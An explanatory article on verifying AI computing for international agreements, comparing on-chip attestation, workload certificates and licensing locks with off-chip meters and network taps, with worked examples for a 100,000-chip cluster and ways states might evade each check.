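# On-chip and off-chip verification of AI computing: blocking, observing, retrofitting and strength of guarantees

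## What is being verified, and where a check can be placed

AI chips are data-center processors specialized for AI work, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of the largest AI models run thousands of them for months at a time. Governments often write AI rules in terms of computing because the chips are physical objects that can be counted, they draw a lot of power, and only a handful of companies can make them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

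AI computing could be verified with on-chip or off-chip mechanisms. On-chip mechanisms are functions built into the AI chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Off-chip mechanisms are separate devices that record, measure or restrict what the chip does, such as recorders on network cables, power meters and locked casings.

Two events in 2026 have made verification somewhat more urgent. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios. If such talks ever produce a limit on AI development, each side will want to know whether the other is complying.

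### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security. The Prover owns or runs the chips and has to show that it complies, and the Verifier checks the Prover's claims. A Prover might be a company answering to a regulator, or a state that answers for the companies on its territory. Under a treaty between rivals, each state is both Prover and Verifier. Even an honest Prover needs to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code from theft, so the Verifier cannot simply ask to see everything.

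The Verifier has two tasks. The first is to check that the Prover did the computing it declared and that this computing satisfied the rule. A Prover could pass off a training run as ordinary service to customers, or declare a run openly and hope that nobody notices a missing approval. The second task is to show that no large use of chips went undeclared, whether on clusters (groups of chips wired to work together) that the Verifier knows about or on hidden ones.

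Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will target the part of this scheme least likely to catch them, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that a Prover could commit a small violation under each task, and that these could add up to a large one. They therefore suggest setting the threshold for each task lower than the threshold in the rule, perhaps at half.

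Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of verification to fail as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at about 20.2 million, of which the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Satellites reliably find facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, but may miss smaller ones. The choice between on-chip and off-chip methods matters mostly for clusters that the Verifier already knows about. The large exception is that a lock shipped with the chip is also present in hidden clusters, whereas a power meter can be fitted only in a building that has been found.

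### An example: one cluster and one rule

Take a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed on average:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

Suppose the Prover must declare any training run above 10^26 operations and have it evaluated before going ahead. An undeclared run that uses the whole cluster reaches that limit in about 29 days, so each day before the Verifier notices lets the Prover complete another 3.5% of the 10^26 operations.

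Neither number is outlandish. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, and the cluster's theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second sits exactly at the size above which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied its reporting requirements to large clusters. (At the EU's present threshold of 10^25, the same cluster would need less than three days.)

A careful cheat would use only part of the cluster. If the Prover hides a tenth of its computing, the run takes about 290 days. At one hundredth it takes almost eight years, by which time the model would probably be worthless. Ten such clusters that each hide a tenth could finish the run in 29 days, as a whole cluster would, provided that the Prover can spread one training run over ten sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a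 Verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centers because of this possibility.

### Inside the data center

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a piece of silicon with fast memory packaged beside it. That memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results while the chip works on them. A server contains several of these chips along with ordinary processors and network cards, and racks hold multiple servers. The boundaries between these units have started to blur. For example, Nvidia sells a rack-sized machine in which 72 GPUs work as one.

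Two kinds of traffic leave a server. Back-end traffic, also called east-west, passes among chips and storage inside the data center. During training the chips have to exchange results constantly and in step, so this network is extremely fast. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, describe clusters in which each GPU has 800 gigabits a second of back-end bandwidth. For the example cluster that makes 8 × 10^16 bits a second, or ten petabytes. Transfers of a few to tens of megabytes finish in about 100 microseconds, and one slow transfer holds up all the chips waiting for it. Any verification device that sits in the path and adds delay will therefore cost the Prover real performance. (A still faster link, Nvidia's NVLink, joins the chips within a single machine.)

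Front-end, or north-south, traffic passes between the cluster and the outside world, and is tiny compared with back-end traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as typical for one link at a data center's edge. That is an eighth of what a single chip has at the back end, though a site will have many such links. In the paper's description, encrypted data arrive at a backbone router, which marks the site's boundary. A gateway decrypts them, and the internal network carries them to the servers. Results leave by the same route in reverse.

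The front end is thus easier to watch, but the computation never passes through it, so a recorder there cannot observe a hidden training run directly. The recorder can still make it hard for the Prover to get the run's results out of the building.

### Commitments and signatures

Two cryptographic tools appear in nearly every proposal, on-chip or off-chip. The first is the hash commitment. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find different data that give the same string. The Prover gives the Verifier the string and keeps the data. If the Verifier later asks for the data, it can hash them and check whether the strings match. Harack, Trager and colleagues stress in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, how little the Prover has to reveal, since the Verifier can pick a small sample from a huge number of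 committed records. Cankaya and colleagues show that if a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find a false record 96% of the time, however many records there are.

A commitment only fixes the data as they were when hashed. If the Prover supplies a false record, the commitment to it will still be valid. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on where the data are recorded and who controls the recording device.

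A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signed statement came from the key's holder and has not changed since. Some recent AI chips hold their own private key, which they can use to sign statements about their identity and the software they run, called attestations. The key is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart note that someone who extracts it from a chip could fake the chip's location reports, and the same would apply to anything else the chip signs.

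### From the circuits to the building's edge

The proposals fall along a line that starts in the silicon and ends where cables enter the building.

| Place | Example | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of the AI chip | Counters of operations; blocks that halt the chip without a valid license | On-chip |
| Firmware of the AI chip | Signed reports of the software that ran | On-chip |
| Casing around a chip or server | A second processor that inspects the chip's data | Disputed |
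| Server and rack | A tap on the network card or cable; a power meter | Off-chip |
| Edge of the building | A gateway that records front-end traffic; a meter on the power feed | Off-chip |

Sources disagree about how to classify the middle row. Ansari describes three designs for counting a chip's operations and classifies them all as on-chip metering. The first scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. The second uses the H100's existing performance counters. The third puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. Baker and colleagues list the third kind, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), under off-chip network taps.

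The classification matters because Scher and Thiergart think that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If that version counts as on-chip, not all on-chip methods have to wait for new chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), counts retrofits as on-chip, listing on-chip mechanisms "including retrofitted mechanisms and remote deactivation capabilities" among its methods for checking chip use.

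A better way to separate on-chip from off-chip verification is by whether the check depends on the Prover's AI chips behaving as they should. Baker and colleagues treat this dependence as the distinctive feature of on-chip verification. An off-chip device can still work when the Verifier distrusts the chip. By this test, the guarantee processor is off-chip even when it shares a casing with the chip, and a firmware counter is on-chip even if a software update adds it years after the sale.

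Some checks are hard to classify as on-chip or off-chip. A tap on all the traffic between chips would have to sit in hardware that is proprietary or that manufacturers package with the AI chip. It would function as an off-chip device but, much like an on-chip feature, would reach data centers only with newly designed equipment. A scheme can also combine the two approaches. In the one Harack and colleagues favor, equipment at the data center's digital perimeter records commitments, and a neutral facility later checks the data behind them using confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides data and code even from the machine's operator.

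### Five measures

Speed is the time between a violation and the Verifier learning of it. Harack and colleagues distinguish when the Prover carries out a computation, when it commits to a record, when the Verifier checks the record, and when anyone acts on the result. Verifiers want short gaps between these steps, but Provers often prefer long ones because old data are less dangerous to reveal. In the example, a monthly check comes too late to catch a run on the full cluster before it finishes, while with a weekly check the run can reach at most about 24% of the limit before it is checked.

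Power to block is the ability to stop a forbidden computation rather than just report it. If a mechanism can only report, other states have to respond with sanctions, export controls or other measures, which takes time. Blocking removes that delay, but it also gives someone the power to shut down another country's data centers. Baker and colleagues treat that as a serious risk and mention approval by several parties as a safeguard.

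Retrofitting means adding a mechanism to chips or data centers already in use. How disruptive this is depends on where the mechanism goes. A device at the building's edge disturbs very little, while installing one for every chip means opening every server. If retrofitting fails, the alternative is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, new chips for the example cluster would cost $3 billion.

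Precision is the smallest departure from declared use that a method can detect. A method with a 10% margin of error would miss the 290-day run described above, while one with a 1% margin would miss only the eight-year run. A run that slow hardly matters if the Prover has a single cluster, but it might if the Prover is a state that owns fifty.

Robustness is how well a mechanism resists a determined cheat. The hardest case is a state that controls the building and its staff, and perhaps the factory that made the chips. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector will find. Absolute tamper-proofing would be too much to ask. Robustness also includes trust between rivals. The Verifier must believe that the mechanism reports truthfully, and the Prover must believe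 that it is not used for spying.

### The usual comparison

The common view is that on-chip methods are precise and can block computation, while off-chip methods suit existing hardware and are easier for rivals to trust. Harack and colleagues make much of this case. They favor on-chip mechanisms because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, because such complex chips are hard to tamper with, and because a chip could help enforce rules directly if it needed remote permission to run at full capability. The drawbacks are that a new feature would take years to spread as new chips replace old ones, and that two rivals could jointly verify an advanced chip only by watching its design and manufacture, which would expose some of the most closely guarded trade secrets in industry. Off-chip devices are further removed from the computation, but Harack and colleagues think it would be much more politically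 feasible for both sides to inspect them.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. On-chip features have direct access to the chip's code and data and could leave the smallest margins of error. With off-chip devices, verifiers have to infer what happened from outside the chip, so these devices are most suitable where a modest amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. But states can retrofit them, and designers can build them for security alone, without the performance demands placed on an AI chip.

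Harack and colleagues count resistance to tampering as a strength of on-chip mechanisms, while Baker and colleagues call hardware security a severe, unsolved problem for them. They differ partly because Harack and colleagues are discussing actors with few resources, while Baker and colleagues are discussing states. Baker and colleagues also qualify two other contrasts between on-chip and off-chip methods. They describe sealed servers that refuse forbidden work, which would let an off-chip method block computing as well as observe it. They also concede that the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware, which weakens the claim that off-chip methods can be retrofitted.

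There is also little sign in the literature that anyone has to choose between on-chip and off-chip verification. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include on-chip verification, and the same four include off-chip verification. The comparison between the two approaches rests more on engineering argument than on trials. Baker and colleagues, who worked from published research and 18 expert interviews, say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

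## How a chip can report what it computed

On-chip reporting starts with a secret that the manufacturer puts into the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Nvidia's GPUs. Each GPU leaves the factory with its own private key fused into the silicon, and Nvidia signs a certificate for that key. The chip also has a small start-up program in read-only memory. The key and this program form the chip's root of trust, so every later check depends on them.

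The next step is secure boot, in which the start-up program loads a piece of firmware only after checking that an approved party has signed it. That firmware checks whatever loads after it, and so on up to the operating system. The firmware and operating system (together, the system software) control what the chip can do from then on, so whoever approves them, usually the vendor, has a lot of power over the chip. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the vendor's authority and give it to a Verifier.

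As the chip loads the firmware, it also computes a hash of it, called a measurement. An Nvidia GPU mixes its fused secret with these measurements to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports. If the Prover loads different firmware, the GPU gets a different key.

To get an attestation, the Verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number and its measurements with the second key and returns them. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. The Verifier then follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.

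Unless someone has physically attacked the chip or built a backdoor into it, the Verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia GPU started up with approved firmware. It does not know whether that firmware stayed in place or what the GPU did next. Baker and colleagues suggest a few ways to cover the time between attestations. One is a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip spends on unapproved firmware. Another is to send requests at random times and demand an answer too quickly for anyone to swap the approved firmware back in, though this may not work in a data center that the Prover has cut off from outside networks for security. Much hardware also lets its owner turn secure boot off. A firmware update could probably remove that option, but vendors who tried this left flaws that others exploited.

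### Snapshots of model weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using trustworthy firmware to record what a chip had trained, and later designs build on this proposal. A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the model's weights, called a shard. At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip, copies its shard to storage that the Prover keeps, and computes a hash of the shard. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the Verifier trusts. If the timing were predictable, the Prover could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

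A shard makes a good fingerprint because it contains millions or billions of numbers, and the training data and settings determine them almost completely. The Prover has to keep a transcript of each training run with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The Verifier can then re-execute parts of the run to test whether the transcript leads to the shard. Shavit thinks it plausible that a Prover could not invent a second, innocent transcript that leads to the same shard, but he does not claim to prove it.

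He also did not expect attestation alone to hold against a state with unlimited physical access to its chips. His scheme therefore includes inspections of randomly chosen chips. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

His formula shows how few inspections a large run requires. Take the example cluster of 100,000 chips and a limit of 10^26 operations, and suppose that the Prover spreads the run over a year to keep it inconspicuous. Shavit cautiously assumes that chips work at their full speed, which here is 10^15 operations a second. The run then takes 1.16 million chip-days, or about 3,200 chips for the whole year, 3.17% of the cluster. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in a 30-day inspection period is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds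 incriminating evidence is therefore

0.0317 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0301

and the number of inspections that gives a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip is

log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.0301) ≈ 75

That is about six chips a month. (Shavit's own figure, for a slightly larger run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, is 60 a year.)

Snapshots from the first 10^26 operations can't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped at the limit. The 75 inspections are therefore enough only to catch a run that continues to twice the limit. To catch a run as it reaches 10^26, the Verifier has to use half the limit in the formula, which raises the number to about 150 inspections a year. That is still a small burden for a $3 billion cluster.

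Slow detection is a bigger weakness. If the Prover uses the whole cluster for a run, inspecting almost any chip would reveal it, but monthly inspections would still be too slow to stop it. Sending each hash to the Verifier's server as soon as the chip computes it would help, if the Verifier trusts the chip enough to rely on its remote reports.

The snapshots also reduce the Prover's performance. At one per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips take 10,000 snapshots a day, or about one every nine seconds. All the chips in a training run may have to wait while one copies its weights. If each pause lasted a fifth of a second, the cluster would lose about 2% of its time. The Verifier could instead accept one snapshot per chip every hundred days, but by the same formula it would then need about 280 inspections a year rather than 75.

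### Certificates for whole workloads

Later designs have chips record much more than weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss reports on the amount of computing, the data, the training techniques and the deployment of finished models. They also want chips to report which other chips they are connected to, perhaps by encrypting the links between them. Some of these functions may need only new firmware or drivers that use security features already on the chip.

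Baker and colleagues go furthest toward a full design, which they call workload certificates. When the Prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be. It does not have to declare the code, because it loads the code onto the machine anyway. The system software then checks the declaration, or logs enough data for someone to check it later. When the job ends, the chip signs a record that could contain hashes of the code, the input data and the resulting model. The signature ties the record to one chip. If the record includes a random number from the Verifier, the chip must have signed the record after the Verifier sent the number and before the Verifier received the record. A restricted version has been available as open-source software since 2023.

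This changes Shavit's scheme in two main ways. A certificate covers the whole job, whereas a snapshot captures one moment of it, and certificates work for inference as well as training. Inspections are still needed, because Baker and colleagues require secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, and someone has to check for evidence of tampering.

A Prover could also delete a certificate it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage where the number can only go up (for example by burning tiny fuses). If the count is 212 and the Verifier has only 211 certificates from that chip, one is missing. The Verifier could also add up the chip-hours on all certificates and compare the total with the hours the chips were running.

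Another way to evade reporting is to mix in rogue chips that keep no records and have them pass instructions or data to the compliant ones. To prevent this, a compliant chip could refuse to work with any neighbor that does not present a certificate showing that it runs the same reporting software.

### Confidential computing and what it costs

Certificates reveal little, but the checks behind them may involve the Prover's weights and code and the Verifier's secret tests. Confidential computing lets both parties put their data into a program that each has examined in advance. The hardware keeps the data encrypted wherever the machine's operator could otherwise read it, and releases the keys only after the attestation succeeds. The program outputs only the result, which may be just "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined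 to run confidential safety evaluations.

Nvidia introduced the feature with Hopper, the H100's generation, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists it for the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin. In the Rubin generation it covers a full rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced at the start of 2026, encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. Google has followed with the TPU 8tx system, whose host processors come from AMD. AMD says this is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). But TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished and that, according to Google's documentation at the time, TPUs still could not be attached to its confidential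 virtual machines. Baker and colleagues also list Huawei and Graphcore among the companies that have built or announced their own versions.

Nvidia claims "near-native performance" for confidential computing. The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares the same jobs on the same machine, with eight B200 GPUs, with the feature on and off.

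| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Inference, software as shipped | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

The arithmetic itself runs as fast as before. The slowdown comes from encrypting data and commands that pass between the GPU and its host processor, and data that pass from one GPU to another. Inference software as shipped does badly because it ends up waiting for each piece of output to travel back to the host before it starts the next step, and a software patch fixes most of that. In training, the GPUs exchange so much data that part of the cost is unavoidable on this hardware. (On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss of throughput, although the larger of two models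 reached its maximum load earlier in confidential mode.)

If a 13% slowdown applied to the example cluster, a run of 10^26 operations would take 33 days instead of 29. This would be equivalent to the Prover losing about 11,500 of its 100,000 chips.

The real overhead could be much higher, because Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine and the example cluster would need 12,500 of that size. Confidential mode currently blocks the direct path between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data for another machine have to go through the host processors over an encrypted channel. That channel carries about 10 gigabytes a second, a tenth of each GPU's back-end bandwidth in the example cluster. A new industry standard for connecting devices securely should remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet shipping for the tested machine.

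The slowdown from confidential computing may matter less for verification than it seems. Certificates require secure boot, but Baker and colleagues treat confidential computing as useful and optional. A Prover could train at full speed with confidential computing off and turn it on only for the Verifier's tests.

However, confidential mode disables the tools programmers use to profile a GPU, to stop secrets from leaking. Ansari's second metering design relies on the H100's performance counters, so it might not work in this mode unless Nvidia made an exception.

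### Seeing everything and understanding it

On-chip methods are precise because the system software can read the chip's instructions and memory directly. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a building switch to a different job, a meter on the building may not detect the change. With certificates, each of those chips would have its own record of the job.

A chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon in the AI chip's package, might provide some of this view without requiring trust in the AI chip's own firmware. It would monitor the traffic between the processor and its memory, which constantly carries weights and data. Baker and colleagues consider tapping this connection very difficult, because it carries terabytes a second and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. A full recording would need terabytes of new storage every second, so the chiplet would have to sample the data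 or process it on the spot. It would also have to come with new chips. Like the guarantee processor, such a chiplet would count as off-chip although it shares the AI chip's package.

The Verifier still has to work out what the reported data mean, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. For example, a certificate can correctly show that a program with a certain hash ran on certain chips, but this does not help much if nobody can tell from the program whether it trains a model.

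An honest Prover would write its code in a standard way and label the weights, but a dishonest one might deliberately make its code hard to interpret. It could also hide the trained weights in output that looks like ordinary text for customers, or generate the training data inside the cluster. The Verifier therefore cannot rely on seeing training data enter the cluster and a model leave it. Shavit ran into a milder form of this problem. Scientists use AI chips for work such as climate modeling, and he found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish those jobs from neural network training.

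Baker and colleagues suggest some partial answers. The rules could require a fixed format for code, which would make unusual programs stand out. The system software could check for patterns that are hard to avoid in training, such as constantly merging updates across all chips. Keeping some tests secret and running them under confidential computing would make it harder for the Prover to design code that passes them. None of these measures is a general solution, and they would need serious testing by people trying to get around them.

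The system software must also be trustworthy, because attestation shows which version is running, but that version may have flaws. Linux has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues note that people have found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. They are more hopeful about hypervisors, the layer of software that keeps virtual machines apart, since some have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system built just for verification could be small too, perhaps small enough to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

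If the Verifier does not trust the chip's designer, it also needs its own reference measurements to compare with the chip's reports. The two sides could produce these together by simulating a compliant start-up. Because firmware takes part in measuring itself, malicious firmware could report the hash of a harmless version. To rule that out, inspectors may have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first start-up code.

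### What 100,000 chips would report

Suppose every chip in the example cluster signs a daily record for each job it worked on. The Verifier would receive at least 100,000 records a day, which at a few kilobytes each come to a few hundred megabytes. If the cluster has a connection to the Verifier, the records can arrive within minutes. A forbidden run on the full cluster would then appear in the records after one day, with 3.5% of the 10^26 operations done.

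The Verifier can add up the records that belong to one job. At the 40% utilization assumed for the cluster, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, but at the chips' theoretical peak they take only 1.16 million. If the records give only time, a job of 2 million chip-days could be above or below the limit of 10^26 operations. A count of the operations would show which, so it is worth having the chip record them, even though counting operations is harder than measuring time.

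The Prover might split the run into ten jobs of 10^25 operations each and pass the weights from each job to the next. The certificates would reveal this if the output hash of one job matched the input hash of the next. But the Prover can change a single number in the weights on an ordinary processor that issues no certificates, and the hashes will no longer match. To prevent this, the Verifier could require all starting weights to be either random or the certified output of an earlier job.

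If the accounts are complete, hiding a tenth of the cluster would leave an obvious gap of 240,000 chip-hours in the 2.4 million that the 100,000 chips produce each day. The Prover would do better to report the hours truthfully but describe the training as serving customers. So the Verifier can rule out a run of 10^26 operations on these chips if nobody has tampered with them and it can tell training from other work. Engineers have made more progress on the first condition than on the second.

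### Chips that never report

These records contain no information about other chips. The Prover might also own 10,000 chips of the same speed, with firmware that keeps no records, in a building the Verifier doesn't know about. Those chips could complete the forbidden run in 290 days while the declared cluster's certificates were all genuine and its chip-hours added up. Better cryptography would not help, because a missing report is suspicious only if the Verifier knows that the chip exists.

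Shavit argued that some chips will have to be exempt from logging until firmware can reliably recognize training, and that the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. In his view, the amount of computing power outside the system determines the smallest violation the system can detect.

That minimum might be large. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI has not traced about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owner, enough for 45 clusters like the one in the example. Many of them are probably in ordinary commercial use, but the Verifier would have to find that out by other means.

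Shavit proposed tracking chips from the few factories that make them and randomly checking that owners still have the chips they registered. The same visits could serve as the inspections for his snapshot scheme. He estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But he assumed 10 million chips worldwide, and there are now about twice as many, which would roughly double the work.

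## How a chip can refuse to compute

The 10,000 unreported chips could finish a forbidden run because a chip that doesn't report keeps working. Under licensing, a chip would stop unless it kept receiving permission to run. If every chip needed a new license each week, the hidden cluster could run for at most a week after its last license, enough for 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or 2.4% of the limit. The Verifier could stop the chips without finding them by not licensing them, although an owner might still get licenses by claiming that the chips were somewhere else.

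### Offline licensing

The idea comes from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) at the research institute RAND, and from a report by the think tank CNAS (2024). As O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, the RAND version has three parts: a license, which is a signed file that allows one chip to do a set amount of work; a meter on the chip that counts the work; and a throttling mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

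Some companies already sell hardware on similar terms. Intel On Demand customers, for example, buy licenses that unlock functions built into their processors.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a firmware update might deliver. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a license and checks four things:

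1. The license carries this chip's ID number.
2. The license's own number is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable figure (not negative, for example).
4. The regulator's signature is valid.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so if an owner replaces the key, the manufacturer's signature no longer matches and the chip will not start. If the license passes the chip's checks, the chip records the license number, adds the allowance to the meter and begins work. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license.

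The scheme is called "offline" because the chip does not need a live connection. The owner of an isolated data center can email a list of chip IDs to the regulator and load the licenses it sends back.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track how long a chip is in use, which is simple to write rules around. His sample license allows 10^15 cycles. At 2 billion cycles a second, roughly the top speed of an H100, that lasts a little under six days. The counter runs at the same rate whether the chip is doing arithmetic or waiting for data, so this kind of license limits how long the chip runs rather than how much arithmetic it does.

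The record of used licenses has to be permanent, or the owner could wipe it and use the same license forever. One option is to burn a fuse on the chip for each license, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses, weekly licenses would run out in less than two years, while monthly ones would last about eight. Alternatively, the chip could send a random number with each request and accept only a license that contains it. Old licenses would then be useless, so the chip would not need a permanent record.

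### Thousands of small locks

A lock in firmware has few parts, and an attacker who disables the meter or the halting mechanism can use the chip without restriction. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of separate locks, called security blocks, into the circuits of each new chip. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance counter, and also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

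Each block sends out a random number and waits for a license signed for that number. A valid license raises the block's allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become wrong. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, then repeat this on every other chip they wanted to use. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to steal from them.

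The blocks take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Fitting them in without slowing the chip is harder, and Petrie needs the help of the leading chip designers to do it.

He also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not defeat them all. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and each license must include 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret. Forging a license would then take about 2^25 guesses, or roughly a year at one guess a second.

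With 1,000 blocks per chip, the example cluster would send out 100 million random numbers, about 1.6 gigabytes, in each round of renewals, and the Verifier would have to sign a license for each number. Petrie notes that this outgoing data may worry operators who keep their data centers cut off from outside networks. The worry is reasonable, because encrypted secrets look just like random numbers and could be sent out in their place.

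All of this is still a design on paper. Ansari describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

### What has to be known about the workload

A chip can stop before a job starts, while it is running, or when permission lapses. These need very different amounts of information.

| When the chip stops | Example | What someone must know about the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Before the job starts | A license for one approved program | Which program and data the chip is about to run |
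| During the job | A remote command, or a built-in limit on the size of a run | What the chip is doing, and together with which other chips |
| When permission lapses | A weekly license that nobody renews | Nothing on the chip, but the Verifier needs another source of evidence |

A lock that stops a chip from starting any work without a license requires only the chip's identity. A lock based on location requires little more information. Neither lock can distinguish one job from another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would deactivate a chip or limit its functions if it moved to an unauthorized area. The paper presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, without claiming perfect security.

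To refuse only forbidden jobs, the chip has to recognize them. Petrie leaves this to future work and suggests licenses that cover only certain model weights or approved workloads. Licensing specific weights would suit inference, where the weights stay the same. During training, the weights change at every step, so the license would have to specify the code and the starting weights instead. Someone would also have to check beforehand that the code does what the Prover claims. Workload certificates have the same unsolved problem.

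Stopping a run partway through is even harder, because each chip counts only its own operations. A run of 10^26 operations split evenly across 100,000 chips comes to 10^21 per chip, and a chip's counter could reach the same total through thousands of small jobs. Distinguishing the two would require reliable reports from the other chips, or limits on the links between them.

Remote disablement leaves that judgment to a person, who sends the chip a command to slow down or shut off. Ansari points out that this would allow enforcement throughout a chip's life, whereas export controls act only at the point of sale. However, Petrie argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and without an internet connection. His blocks therefore work as a deadman's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps approving its use.

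Letting a license lapse needs the least information on the chip and works even if the Prover cuts every cable. It can also help the Verifier enforce the reporting methods described earlier. CNAS suggests using licenses against an owner who refuses to take part in a legally required verification process, and an inspector who finds chips missing from a data center could likewise stop licensing them.

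A simpler way to shut down a cluster that the Verifier knows about is to unplug it. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could probably confirm this from the site's power draw and what they know of its backup generators, perhaps with thermal imaging as well. But unplugging requires the cooperation of the Prover or its power supplier, and it also stops any unrelated computing in the same building.

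### Quantity without purpose

A license counter can limit how much computing the Prover does, but it cannot distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. The RAND paper considers meters for many quantities besides clock cycles, including energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory or to other chips. These measurements give some clues about the workload. For instance, heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are working on one job. But according to O'Gara and colleagues' summary, that traffic could come from either distributed training or distributed inference.

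The Verifier could try to prevent a forbidden run solely by limiting the number of operations it licenses. To guarantee that the example cluster never completes 10^26 operations on one model within a year, the Verifier would have to license fewer than 10^26 operations a year in total. The cluster can do that much work in 29 days, so its chips would stand idle for about 92% of the year. A limit that strict makes sense only if the aim is to stop nearly all use. If a rule allows ordinary work and forbids only certain runs, the license is useful mainly for acting on evidence from other sources.

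### After the last license

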